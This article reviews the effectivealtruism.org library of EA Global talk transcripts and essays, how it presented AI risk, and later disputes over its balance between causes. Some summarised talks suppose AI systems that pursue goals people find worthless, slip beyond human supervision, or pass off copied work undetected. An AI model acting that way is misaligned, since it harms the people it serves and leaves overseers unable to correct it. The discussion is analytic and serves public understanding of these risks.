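# The effectivealtruism.org library of introductory articles and EA Global talk transcripts, and how it presented AI risk

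## What the library contains and how it was built

Effectivealtruism.org is the main public introduction to effective altruism (EA), a project and movement to find the best ways to help others and act on them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs the site, which has an introductory essay, pages on courses and conferences, and a library of articles that CEA built mostly between 2016 and 2020. Most of the articles are transcripts of conference talks, some of which are about the dangers and governance of artificial intelligence.

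CEA got its name in December 2011, when people around two young organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, voted on a name for the umbrella body over both. According to Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism*, nobody planned for "effective altruism" to become the name of a movement as well. CEA also runs EA Global, a conference series called Effective Altruism Summit until 2015, and the EA Forum, a discussion site that opened in September 2014 and was run by volunteers until CEA took it over in July 2017. CEA records most EA Global talks, and many have full transcripts, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Global*. Those transcripts went into the library, much of which CEA later copied to the Forum.

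Four terms come up constantly in this material. A *cause area* is a broad problem that one might work on, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders usually build it from three claims: that people who will live far in the future matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do today can predictably affect how their lives go. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. (A longtermist has an obvious reason to care about such risks, but one can also worry about extinction purely for the sake of people already alive.)

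The last term, *AI alignment*, is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the goal of long-term AI safety in nearly the same words. It defines "human values" roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, once they have had the chance to reflect.

### From landing page to archive

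The site went live in early 2015, probably in February. In *Announcing EffectiveAltruism.org*, Alterman called it a "minimal viable product" and meant it to become the "central landing page" for everybody curious about EA, from students to wealthy donors. Alterman was then busy with the imminent launch of EA Ventures, a funding scheme that opened on 27 February 2015, which dates the announcement. The first version was thin, with a page of organisations that had no descriptions. Alterman's list of possible additions included profiles of individual members, better "About" text to show that EA was an intellectual movement, and an "engagement funnel" with different ways in for different levels of commitment. One early commenter asked whether the site was for newcomers, since somebody who already knew the basic ideas had no reason to come back.

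CEA's answer in 2016 was yes, for the time being. Snowden (2016), in *New version of effectivealtruism.org*, announced a rebuilt site on 5 August, a few hours before its formal launch at EA Global in San Francisco. Snowden's reasoning started from search traffic: the site was the first result for anyone who typed "effective altruism" into Google, so it ought to give a fuller overview and "represent the community well". The new version had four main parts:

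- a long read introducing effective altruism;
- short replies to common questions and objections, with links to further reading;
- links to the best introductory material elsewhere;
- an interactive tool for choosing between cause areas, which took users through a series of questions and was still in beta.

The tool, adapted from an existing flowchart, seems to have been the weakest part. A reader complained the next day that text overlapped lines and ran off the edge of buttons, and advised dropping the flowchart until a professional could redraw it. Another guessed that hardly anyone with an objection to EA would find the page of objections. Snowden described most of the content as introductory but promised more advanced material later, and hoped to make the site "a real hub for the community". That ambition meant that texts for two quite different kinds of reader would end up on one site.

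CEA added pages for newcomers on particular cause areas. *The Long-Term Future* (Whittlestone, 2017), which a library record dates to 16 November 2017, gave reasons for and against caring about the long-term future. Similar pages covered global health and development and animal welfare. The more advanced material was mainly talk transcripts. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) is an early example on AI, and more transcripts followed from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 conferences.

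By 2021 the site had become a low priority for CEA. On 23 March of that year, Aaron Gertler, who oversaw the site's content, described the plan to play it down in a reply under *AMA*, by Addison and Deere (2021), an open question session with two of CEA's software engineers. Gertler wanted to rework the introductory articles and the "Get Involved" section, which together accounted for nearly everything people read on the site. Gertler described the rest as "some old transcripts and blog posts archived there", which CEA would gradually copy to the Forum over the year. The Forum would become the portal to a wider range of EA content, while effectivealtruism.org would remain as a landing page because it had a good address and search ranking.

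A few days later, Gertler reported that of roughly 2,500 visitors in the previous week, more than 1,000 had clicked through to the introductory "Key Ideas" series or the Resources page, and fewer than 100 had opened any article from the homepage reading list. The figures cover only one week, but together with the remark about what people read, they suggest that the transcripts had a small audience on the site itself, and that someone who first encountered EA through a search engine in 2021 would most likely have read an introduction and little else.

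A pseudonymous commenter in the thread thought the neglect was a missed opportunity. The commenter argued that running the site could easily be a full-time job, with experiments on which content worked best and regular reports on traffic, and suggested that CEA might hand it to another organisation. Max Dalton of CEA replied that CEA would consider offers but was more likely to build up the capacity in-house. CEA later added a new introductory essay in 2022 and redesigned the site in 2025, keeping the older library online through both changes.

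### The catalogue

In August 2026 the site's articles page opened with nine featured readings, followed by about a hundred "other articles". The nine are essays and journalism rather than conference talks. One is *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper also wrote the one on human-made pandemics, and Benjamin Todd wrote the one on reducing existential risks in general. The others include Nate Soares on caring, Toby Ord on cost-effectiveness and Max Roser on how the world can be both awful and much better than it was. *Resources*, the site's page of videos, books and podcasts, listed the same nine in October 2026.

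Among the hundred or so other articles, ten have titles that concern AI or machine learning:

- *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence*
- *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey)
- *Fireside Chat: AI governance*
- Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment*
- Rohin Shah, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*
- Asya Bergal, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*
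- Cullen O'Keefe, *The Windfall Clause*
- Baobao Zhang, *How social science research can inform AI governance*
- Chongli Qin, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*
- Andreas Stuhlmüller, *Training ML Systems to Answer Open-ended Questions*

Ten in a hundred titles are about AI, which is a noticeable share but not a dominant one. About seventeen items on the same list are about farmed animals, wild animals or meat substitutes. Counting titles is a crude measure, though, because it misses whatever Toby Ord or Will MacAskill said about AI in their question sessions and gives a talk on a technical research agenda the same weight as an essay that CEA put in front of every beginner.

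The August list is also incomplete, so ten is best read as a minimum. At least two more AI talks have appeared on the site but are not in the list. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) argued for measured scepticism, and a talk by Askell (2018) covered what social scientists could contribute to AI safety. The list also omits two other talks from that year, *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)* (Beckstead and Wiblin, 2018) and *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?* (MacAskill, 2018).

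The page lists very different kinds of items together, most of them without dates. Roughly three-quarters are transcripts of talks, interviews and question sessions. CEA's editors wrote a paragraph of introduction for each transcript and lightly edited the speech "for clarity" or "for readability", but kept the spoken manner. The speaker's slides often appear between the paragraphs. Nobody updated the transcripts later, so each one records what one person told one audience in one year, including remarks about what happened at the conference the day before.

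Those audiences mostly knew the subject already. Dewey warned listeners that the talk was not framed as "the perfect introduction to this area" for people not somewhat familiar with it. Rob Wiblin began the conversation with Nick Beckstead by asking who had heard their podcast interview from a couple of months earlier, to avoid repeating it. A newcomer who found either page through a search engine would have lacked context that the speakers assumed.

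CEA meant the library's introductory essays and cause pages for beginners. The global health page was in the "Key Ideas" series throughout Gertler's time at CEA, and in March 2021 Gertler planned to move it and the animal welfare page nearer the top. Other essays are for people already in the movement. Examples include Stefan Schubert's essay on cause-neutrality and the one Schubert wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt on why communities of do-gooders should be exceptionally considerate.

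The library also contains reprints, such as *Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others*, which Scott Alexander posted in December 2010, before CEA had a name. Some of these older texts were easy to read and others were not, and CEA did not always sort them well. Until March 2021, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* was second on the homepage reading list, right after a brief introduction to EA. The pseudonymous commenter pointed out in Addison and Deere's thread that it had slides full of complex equations and assumed that readers already understood existential risk. Gertler agreed, said the change was overdue, and removed the piece from the introductory series within days, though it was still in the general catalogue in 2026.

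The newsletters are the oddest items, because they were written for people who had already signed up and went out of date within weeks. The list includes four issues of the EA Newsletter from 2017 and 2018 and one issue of a newsletter for local groups. The EA Newsletter of 7 November 2017, which is on the site but not on the list, went to 48,229 subscribers and ended with job openings at GiveWell, the Good Food Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project.

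### Where the talks go now

The library has no transcripts from conferences after 2020, so all its EA Global talks on AI predate ChatGPT by at least about two years. The conferences have continued, and *Upcoming conferences* listed EA Global in San Francisco in February 2026 and in London that May.

The copying to the Forum began before Gertler described it. Between 25 June and 16 July 2020, CEA's "EA Global" account there posted sixteen transcripts, each with a link to the video. Nearly all of them are also in the effectivealtruism.org catalogue, so for a while CEA was publishing the same text in both places. Older talks were copied too. The Forum version of MacAskill (2018), for instance, is marked as a crosspost from effectivealtruism.org.

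Regular transcripts then stopped on the Forum as well. The last batch, short talks from a 2020 virtual conference, is dated January 2021 on the EA Forum. CEA posted the talks from its next event, EA Global: Reconnect, as videos with almost no text. By July 2026 the EA Global account had 383 posts, and the newest was a lone transcript, about two years old, of a Boston session on US-China relations. Fewer than 383 of the posts are transcripts, because some are only placeholders, like the one for a London talk by MacAskill (2017), where CEA said it had not made a transcript yet and invited volunteers to help.

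The recordings from EA Global 2015 were officially hosted on YouTube by May 2016, as jefftk noted in *EA Global Videos*. After 2020, CEA largely stopped turning talks into text but kept recording them. Nathan and Darnell (2023), in *2022 EA conference talks are now live*, announced a year's worth of recordings on the YouTube channel, and CEA recorded more than 100 talks in 2023 even after cutting back to save money. Bergman's podcast *EAG Talks* carries talks from 2025 and refers listeners to YouTube for the video.

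The articles page was still online in November 2026, with its *Articles* heading and the same division into featured and other pieces. By then CEA had reorganised the *Resources* page around four starting points for newcomers and eighteen selected videos, with a link to the YouTube channel for more conference talks.

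## The case for AI risk in the articles and talks of 2014 to 2020

The library never presented one unified argument for worrying about AI. On the beginners' page about the long-term future, Whittlestone argued at length that human extinction would be a colossal loss, but hardly mentioned AI. The speakers at EA Global discussed AI in detail but mostly assumed that their audience cared about the distant future, so a newcomer had to combine Whittlestone's argument with theirs.

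### A sum about the far future

Whittlestone gave the argument in four steps:

1. The long-term future has enormous potential for good or evil, because our descendants could live for billions or trillions of years.
2. People today can probably do things that affect it to a non-negligible degree.
3. Individuals and society currently neglect such work.
4. So actions aimed at shaping the long-term future have extremely high expected value, higher than any action aimed at nearer benefits.

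*Expected value* here means the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The third step matters because extra work on a problem usually brings diminishing returns, so the same effort tends to achieve more on a neglected problem.

The main text mentions AI once, in a passage on preventing technologies from causing vast suffering. Whittlestone's other examples include cutting carbon emissions, researching the safety of new technologies in general, improving global cooperation, and spreading altruism. A footnote cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who thought caring about the long run was common sense but conceded that prioritising existential risk from AI might seem counterintuitive. That may be why a page for beginners mostly left AI out.

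The numbers come in support of the first and last steps. Whittlestone thinks it overconfident to put less than a 1% chance on civilisation lasting a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If it does last that long, the page supposes a further 1% chance that people settle space, where they might survive for up to 100 trillion years, about as long as stars will go on shining. The expected length of the future is then:

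0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

In a footnote, Whittlestone multiplies one of the two 1% chances by 1.000001, which raises the total by 10,000 years. The main text attributes the gain to cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million, and gives it as 1,000 to 10,000 years to allow for a tenfold overestimate. By comparison, ending all war or curing the most common and deadly diseases might make the present century go twice as well, which is like adding 100 years. On these figures, the cut in extinction risk is 10 to 100 times better. Whittlestone then lowers its value "very conservatively" to 100 years, and still finds it comparable to the greatest victory anyone could win today.

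That 100 years is less conservative than it looks. If nobody settles space, a 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected future of 10 million years, and multiplying that chance by 1.000001 adds only 10 years, a tenth of the benchmark. About 99.9% of the expected future in the original calculation comes from an outcome that Whittlestone gives a 1 in 10,000 chance.

There is also a mismatch between the text and the footnote, and it works in the argument's favour. Most readers would take "one in a million" to mean an absolute change, from a 1% chance of survival to 1.0001%. The footnote's change is relative and a hundred times smaller, from 1% to 1.000001%. The choice matters a lot:

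| Assumption | Expected future | Gain from the footnote's relative change | Gain from an absolute change of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible space settlement | 10 billion years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| Earth only | 10 million years | 10 years | 1,000 years |

The argument therefore holds without space settlement on the ordinary reading, by a factor of ten, but not on the reading Whittlestone calculated. A donor would also need to know the costs, but Whittlestone compares the value of two results without estimating how much money or work either would take. She admits in the footnote that a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk may be harder than it sounds, since many separate threats could cause extinction.

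### Whittlestone's objections and replies

The page gives nearly as much room to reasons for rejecting the argument as to the argument. The most damaging reason, if true, is a *person-affecting view* of ethics, on which an action is good or bad only if it is good or bad for people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. Extinction would still be terrible for those who died, but the loss of billions of future years would harm nobody, so almost everything would drop out of the sum.

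Whittlestone replies with the *non-identity problem*. Government policies affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. If a government wrecks the climate for short-term growth, the people who later suffer might never have existed under a better policy, so on a person-affecting view it has not harmed them. Whittlestone finds this conclusion so counterintuitive that it counts against the view, and suggests judging actions by how good they are for the world as a whole. The reply only partly succeeds. It gives a reason to care how well future people live, but the sum also depends on the claim that it is bad if they never live at all, which someone could reject while still caring how well future people live.

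Whittlestone included the basis for a simpler answer only in a footnote. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though with a good deal of subjective judgement. A risk that large would matter to people alive today, whatever one thinks about the trillions not yet born.

Another objection is that nobody can predict how their actions will affect the far future. It is much easier to find past actions that had large knock-on benefits than to identify which actions will have them next. Whittlestone agrees that this is difficult, but thinks some opportunities seem likely to affect the far future, and that uncertainty is a reason to do research and build the ability to act later.

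Expected value reasoning faces two objections. Some people reject it in principle, either because any non-zero chance of infinite value would outweigh everything else, or because they think it right to accept a lower expected value for more certainty. Whittlestone answers that such risk aversion can lead to inconsistent preferences that others could exploit, but notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends it as rational. Other people accept the principle but distrust the estimates. If this speculative calculation suggests far more good than the average cause does, the calculation is fairly likely to be wrong, and the estimate should be lowered. Whittlestone agrees, and says that the case relies on wider considerations than the calculation. That is true of the general case for taking the future seriously, but the calculation is the only support on the page for the claim that a tiny cut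 in risk is better than a cure for the worst diseases.

Whittlestone also warns that the argument needs "a decent probability of success", because otherwise the same reasoning could justify any long shot. That condition is hard to reconcile with a calculation in which nearly all the value depends on a chance of one in 10,000. Somebody might also accept all four steps and still work on poverty or disease, because they expect healthier and richer people to handle the future better. Whittlestone thinks this is reasonable for people who see little immediate risk of extinction, or little they could do about it.

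### Dewey's two kinds of risk

Dewey was in charge of AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, and the 2017 talk supplied much of what the long-term future page left out. It starts from *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. The definition is deliberately broad, so AI that automates science would qualify, and AI that runs companies or parts of government might too. Dewey showed a graph of energy use in which traditional biofuels shrink to a small part of the total during the Industrial Revolution, and suggested that people could similarly come to exert most of their influence on the world through AI.

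After talking to many AI researchers, Dewey put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at greater than 10%. The organisation had said "20 years" in 2016, and Dewey fixed the date so that it would not move back each year. By late 2026 that figure looks cautious. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, with a median estimate of 2040. However, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

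Dewey divided the dangers into *strategic risks* and *misalignment risks*. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of transformative AI. They might race each other or start a pre-emptive conflict, and a winner might use its advantage against most people's interests. Misalignment risks arise if people hand most of their influence to AI systems before anyone has solved alignment. The two are connected because a developer who spends time and money on safety has less to spend on racing.

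For an example of unreliability, Dewey used a picture of a panda that somebody had altered so that an image classifier would get it wrong. Dewey was careful to call this only a simple illustration of misalignment, and named two research aims that went further:

- **Reward learning.** It is easy to give a system a measurable goal, such as the amount of money in a bank account, but most things people care about aren't measurable like that. Researchers would want a system to learn the goal by interacting with people, and to act conservatively when it is unsure and the stakes are high.
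- **Reliability.** Developers can train a system in only a small part of the situations it will eventually meet, so they need assurance that it won't behave very differently in the rest.

Dewey didn't claim to know how hard any of this would be. Some researchers expected ordinary AI progress to solve alignment, others thought the work was already overdue, and most were in between. Dewey still thought it made sense to start early, because at worst the field's problems would turn out to be easier than expected.

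This led to *field building*, which meant getting talented people to spend their careers on these problems before transformative AI arrived. A funder can at least measure whether a field is growing, whereas nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-run course of civilisation. The route was fairly clear for misalignment, since machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to groups around Stuart Russell in Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and was planning a fellowship for PhD students. Strategic risks had no natural academic home, and Dewey called the work on them so far "pretty scattered and experimental". When asked about slowing AI down instead, Dewey doubted that funders had good ways to do it, and added that safety research needs fairly capable systems to study.

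In the talk, Dewey gives a probability that transformative AI will come but no probability that it will end in catastrophe, and refers to the long-run trajectory of civilisation without arguing that it matters. Listeners who had come to EA through AI or longtermism could fill in these gaps themselves, but Dewey's warning that the talk wasn't an ideal introduction was fair.

### Growth, alignment and governance

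Other pieces took quite different approaches to AI. The earliest, Christiano's *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), first appeared on a personal blog called Rational Altruist. The copy on effectivealtruism.org is dated 23 August 2013, but the year should be 2014. The talks by Shah, O'Keefe, Garfinkel and Bergal were on both the site and the EA Forum. Dafoe's was probably only on the Forum, because the copy there doesn't link to a version on effectivealtruism.org and the site's August 2026 catalogue doesn't list one.

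Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave human-level AI more than a 1-in-5 chance of arriving within Christiano's lifetime, and expected three large effects. The first was economic growth at least ten times faster. Around 10,000 years ago, world output took over 1,500 years to double. The doubling time fell to about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth, so another speed-up would be consistent with history. The second was a collapse in wages once machines could do everything people do. Christiano expected both to be good for people on balance.

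The third effect worried Christiano most. Today, human beings are almost the only force that deliberately shapes the future. If machines make most decisions, some of them might pursue goals that people find worthless, and this would not require a sudden leap by one machine. He imagined an automated PepsiCo that seeks profit for its own sake in an economy too large for people to supervise, as if 7 billion humans were trying to manage 7 trillion knowledge workers. He called this effect more speculative than the other two and easier to prevent through coordination, but more important in the long run.

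Shah, in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, put the basic case more modestly. AI smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, which might be bad for us just as our dominance has been bad for gorillas. This means that we ought to have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI to be beneficial, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming. Shah thought we had no such reason.

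Most of the talk is about how to get one. Shah separates *outer alignment*, the problem of specifying what we want, from *inner alignment*, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal that looked the same in training. A system trained on tic-tac-toe might still try to get three in a row when it plays Connect Four, and lose. For outer alignment, Shah described systems that infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback. A system that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. But people cannot easily judge a system's work without knowing how it was done. If an AI writes a novel by copying from five books in a library, a person might have to read the whole library to detect the copying. Like Dewey, Shah began with a warning, which was that the talk assumed basic familiarity with the arguments for AI risk.

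Dafoe (2017) covered strategic risks, beginning with war. Most wars are small, but the few largest cause most of the deaths, so someone who wants to reduce deaths from war should study the rare, enormous ones. Dafoe applied the same reasoning to extinction. A billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10,000 trillion lives. That figure doesn't depend on space settlement, but it also isn't discounted for the chance that humanity dies out sooner. Dafoe presented such numbers as aids to thinking.

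Dafoe also gave a probability that AI would go badly, which Dewey's talk had not. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction. Multiplying that by Dewey's 10% gives a one in 200 chance of such an outcome by 2036. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because the two figures use different definitions of AI. Removing one five-thousandth of a risk that size would lower the absolute probability by one in a million.

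A conjecture that Dafoe reported shows the link between Dewey's two kinds of risk most clearly. Perhaps alignment is not very hard for developers who have time to test the final system, but almost impossible for those who don't. If so, preventing a race is very important. Dafoe thought that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible, and hoped instead for institutions with a written constitution, enough transparency for outsiders to check on them, and a peaceful way to replace their leaders.

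*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, 2019) asked what should happen if everything goes well with AI. It proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits, roughly those above 1% of the world's economic output. The obligation would rise with profits, like an income tax, and cost almost nothing at ordinary profit levels. O'Keefe argued that American law would allow this, since courts had upheld corporate philanthropy in all seven cases where shareholders challenged it. The weak point is enforcement, because a company that rich might be able to ignore a contract, and O'Keefe accepted that the project would not solve that problem.

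### The sceptical talks

Garfinkel objected to the step from "AI will change the world" to "we should work on AI". Longtermists care about leverage, the ability to push things in a direction that is foreseeably and lastingly better. The Industrial Revolution changed nearly everything, but it is hard to think of anything an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make it go better for people today.

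Garfinkel also had doubts about each of the more specific reasons to work on AI. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but there was little research on how likely, and a medium-sized war might not affect the far future. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but apart from the major religions, there are few examples of choices that lasted for many centuries. The published case that AI might cause catastrophic accidents was mostly Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, written before the rise of deep learning. In the standard story, one system makes a massive jump in ability, receives a simple goal such as making paperclips, and ruins the world in pursuit of it. In machine learning, by contrast, a system tends to become capable gradually as developers give it feedback, and it can learn things that nobody could specify precisely, such as how to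 recognise a face.

Replies on the Forum disputed both points. One commenter argued that AI differed from the Industrial Revolution because an AI accident might kill everybody and safety research could make that less likely. The same commenter thought it hardly mattered whether goals or abilities came first, since a catastrophe was possible either way. Garfinkel still thought AI safety and governance looked better than most areas, partly because fewer than about a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. But Garfinkel wanted how much EA committed to AI to depend on the strength of the arguments, and warned of "justification drift", where a community keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons. Asked for an example, Garfinkel described moving from worrying mostly about accidents to worrying more about war and instability. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic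 AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview, later covered much of the same ground.

CEA first posted "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" on the Forum from an account called "Centre for Effective Altruism", without Garfinkel's name in the headline. One reader reported that a friend had mistaken the talk for an official CEA statement. CEA then added the name and renamed the account "EA Global Transcripts".

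Bergal, in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, took up a narrower question in 2020: whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. If it was, fewer altruists should go into machine learning and more should work on slow projects such as reforming institutions. Bergal, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, examined three reasons for thinking so:

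- **Experts disagree that it is close.** When the economist Robin Hanson asked veteran researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, they said 5–10% of the way, which implies another 300 to 400 years. A larger survey with a similar question implied 36. The answers also changed a good deal with the wording, so Bergal gave surveys little weight (which is awkward for Dafoe's 5% as well).
- **Computing power will run out.** The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 11.5-fold a year since 2012, mostly because companies spent more. A run cost around $10 million in 2018, and at that rate it would cost about 1% of American GDP by 2022. Bergal expected growth to slow, but was unsure how much that would slow AI.
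- **Current methods are not enough.** Neural networks might never learn to reason about causes, or investors might lose patience first. Bergal found no strong evidence either way.

Bergal declined to answer the 5% question because the answer kept changing with new evidence, and expected much to be settled within the next five years. The 20-year period ends in 2040, which is also the median estimate for full automation from Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters of late 2026.

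## The dispute over how much space AI should have

People in EA have argued since at least 2018 about how much of the movement's introductory material should be about AI. The argument intensified that year over the second edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, CEA's e-book introducing EA's main ideas. Max Dalton, who compiled it with Stefan Schubert and ran CEA from 2019 to 2023, explained that the book had grown out of a sequence of articles on effectivealtruism.org, so it contained only pieces that CEA had produced or that others had presented at its events.

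### The 2018 Handbook

One reader counted pages and found that AI filled 45.7% of the sections on causes. The reader thought this would lead anyone to believe the community had agreed that AI risk was clearly the most important cause. The articles on global poverty and animal welfare made the imbalance worse, because more than half of each gave reasons why someone might not choose that cause, many of them about the far future.

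Part of the explanation is how the material was produced. CEA had commissioned its articles on poverty, animals and the long-term future together, and each gave the case for its cause, common worries about it, and reasons to choose a different one. It had commissioned nothing similar on AI, so the book mostly used EA Global talks instead, and a conference speaker on AI has little reason to spend much of the talk on reasons to choose a different cause.

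Dalton apologised for how the poverty and animal articles came across and for not consulting more widely, but defended including several articles on AI. Dalton argued that AI was a more unusual subject than global health or animal welfare and "more susceptible to misinterpretation", so readers needed more background. CEA relabelled the book as its own handbook and planned four additions, including research on the disputed evidence for deworming. CEA then changed leadership, prioritised the new Forum, and postponed the third edition without setting a release date.

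### Three views of what an introduction is for

Dalton's defence is better than the page count makes it look. Most people already accept that it is bad for a child to die of malaria, and a trial can measure how many deaths the nets prevent. To take AI risk seriously, a reader has to follow a long argument about systems that nobody has built yet, and a shortened version can easily sound like science fiction. Equal space would leave readers understanding the two causes unequally well. (The argument was stronger in 2018, when few readers had ever used a chatbot, though alignment still takes some explaining.)

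Honesty is another reason to give AI so much space. If the people most involved in EA think AI is the biggest problem, an introduction mainly about malaria nets would attract newcomers under false pretences. CEA's *Moderation and Content* (2022) rejects this as "bait and switch". One defender of the Handbook went further, arguing that the most involved people favour the far future because they have better access to the arguments, and the arguments support it.

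People who want the material to reflect the membership first appeal to CEA's name. In August 2024 Zach Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that the community was CEA's "team, not its customers". One commenter replied by imagining a Center for Medical Studies that gets about 80% of its money from a group interested only in cardiology, and that hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes a whole conference to it. The commenter thought this was fine, but not under a name that implies a balanced view of medicine. Another argued that much of CEA's power comes from being seen as the community's representative, and that people gave it this power on condition that it acts for them.

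A former CEA employee answered that CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not for Effective Altruists. Another commenter thought the obligation to reflect members' views depended on the activity. On this view, CEA may run its conference largely as it likes because anyone can organise a rival one, but a student group has a stronger obligation because a university can usually sustain only one EA group. By that test the website is more like the student group, since there is only one effectivealtruism.org and people who search for the movement by name find it first. The case for reflecting members' views is therefore stronger for the site than for most other things CEA does.

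The remaining view is that an introduction should teach principles and favour no cause. CEA is more confident in general ideas, such as that saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten, than in most projects based on them. People who disagree about causes also share these ideas, and can use them to change course when the evidence changes. Robinson recalled being unmoved by a friend who spent years promoting AI safety without mentioning EA. Robinson became interested only after joining Open Philanthropy and spending many hours talking to people who had different priorities but the same principles. One person's experience is weak evidence about other people, but it shows why someone who wants more work on AI might still prefer an introduction that isn't mainly about AI.

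Principles need examples, and critics suspect that whoever chooses the examples is also choosing which causes to promote, though they disagree about which causes those are. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, strongly agrees with the principles-first approach but worries that people can use it as cover for promoting "the classic mix of cause areas". hbesceli (2026), who worked at CEA until March 2026, has nearly the opposite worry. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* argues that if community builders guide newcomers towards conclusions the builders have already reached, how to do the most good is no longer an open question. It also describes effectivealtruism.org as more oriented towards persuading than informing.

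Tristan Katz replied that a science teacher can explain how a cell works and still encourage students to question things. When someone asked whether EA's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology, Katz said no and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison.

### The homepage list, 2017 to 2021

The imbalance on the website outlasted the dispute over the Handbook. A critic pointed out in 2022 that from late 2017 to early 2021 the landing page had listed at least three articles on longtermist or AI causes, all above its one article on animal welfare, and that it had listed none on global poverty.

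The gap had come to light in March 2021, in the thread where Aaron Gertler described CEA's plans for the site. A commenter complained that global health was missing from the reading list. This puzzled Gertler at first, because the "Key Ideas" series had included it throughout Gertler's time at CEA, but the commenter meant a separate, shorter list on the homepage. That list did lack the global health article, which its readers could reach only through a "Read More" link to the Resources page. Gertler added the article and planned to show the same readings everywhere so that CEA would no longer have several lists to maintain. Gertler said the short list hadn't come to mind because so few visitors used it, but that this didn't excuse the oversight.

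Both were right, but about different lists. CEA's introduction did include global health. Its omission from the site's front page was probably an accident, since the editor didn't know about it and fixed it as soon as they found out. But the omission had lasted more than three years, at a time when poverty was the most popular cause in the community's own survey.

Gertler's reply also does not account for the Resources page. The commenter said the page had been virtually identical to the 2018 Handbook until some modest recent changes, and thought the Handbook's faults mattered far more on a site with the movement's name. CEA, which ran the site, had apologised for the Handbook three years earlier. Dalton agreed that it was a shame the page and the Handbook were still "quite similar".

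### CEA's admissions and the third Handbook

CEA has since accepted most of these complaints. On its page *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, it concedes that the 2018 Handbook "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but reflected the views of some CEA staff. It also acknowledges the gap in the homepage list and says the Resources page was skewed towards longtermism. The page's other errors of balance are weak animal content at EA Global in 2015 and 2016, a "Leaders Forum" with mostly longtermist guests, and an advanced course that neglected poverty and animals. None of these errors favoured poverty or animals over the long-term future, which makes it hard to attribute them all to chance.

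On the Forum in 2022, Dalton took personal responsibility for several of these mistakes, but he thought the mistake was often calling a project "EA", which implied a higher standard of representativeness, rather than running the project at all. He did not concede that CEA had favoured the wrong causes.

The critic replied that the third Handbook, by then online, had the same fault. The critic thought it was if anything labelled worse, because CEA had at least added a note to the second edition saying that it had chosen the contents and that others might disagree. Gertler, who had adapted the third edition from an introductory course and had since left CEA, thought it much more balanced. Gertler counted three sections with a near-term focus, four with a longtermist focus (including the one on careers) and one neutral section of criticisms.

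The critic disputed the count, arguing that much of the essential reading in the three "near-term" sections was about general ideas such as triage, while the sections on longtermism, existential risk and emerging technologies argued directly for particular causes. Gertler answered that the general essays mostly used near-term examples, but agreed that the book lacked detailed pieces on topics like malaria prevention. The critic acknowledged that Gertler had done more consultation than they had realised, having written to four people who worked on other causes and received useful comments from two.

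Dalton replied that CEA was trying to represent expert opinion, not to give causes equal weight or to represent everybody who filled in the EA Survey. Dalton guessed that expert opinion was 70–80% in favour of longtermist work or work on existential risk. A Handbook that leaned towards longtermism was therefore consistent with CEA's aim, and the disagreement was now about the aim itself.

### CEA's policy since 2022

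Another commenter asked Dalton to publish figures for the other causes. CEA did so that October in *Moderation and Content*, which covers effectivealtruism.org, the Handbook and EA Global. About a third of introductory content goes to principles. Half of the rest, or about a third of the total, goes to existential risk, "especially AI risk and pandemic risk". CEA gave no separate figure for AI. Global development gets about 13% of the total and animal welfare 10%.

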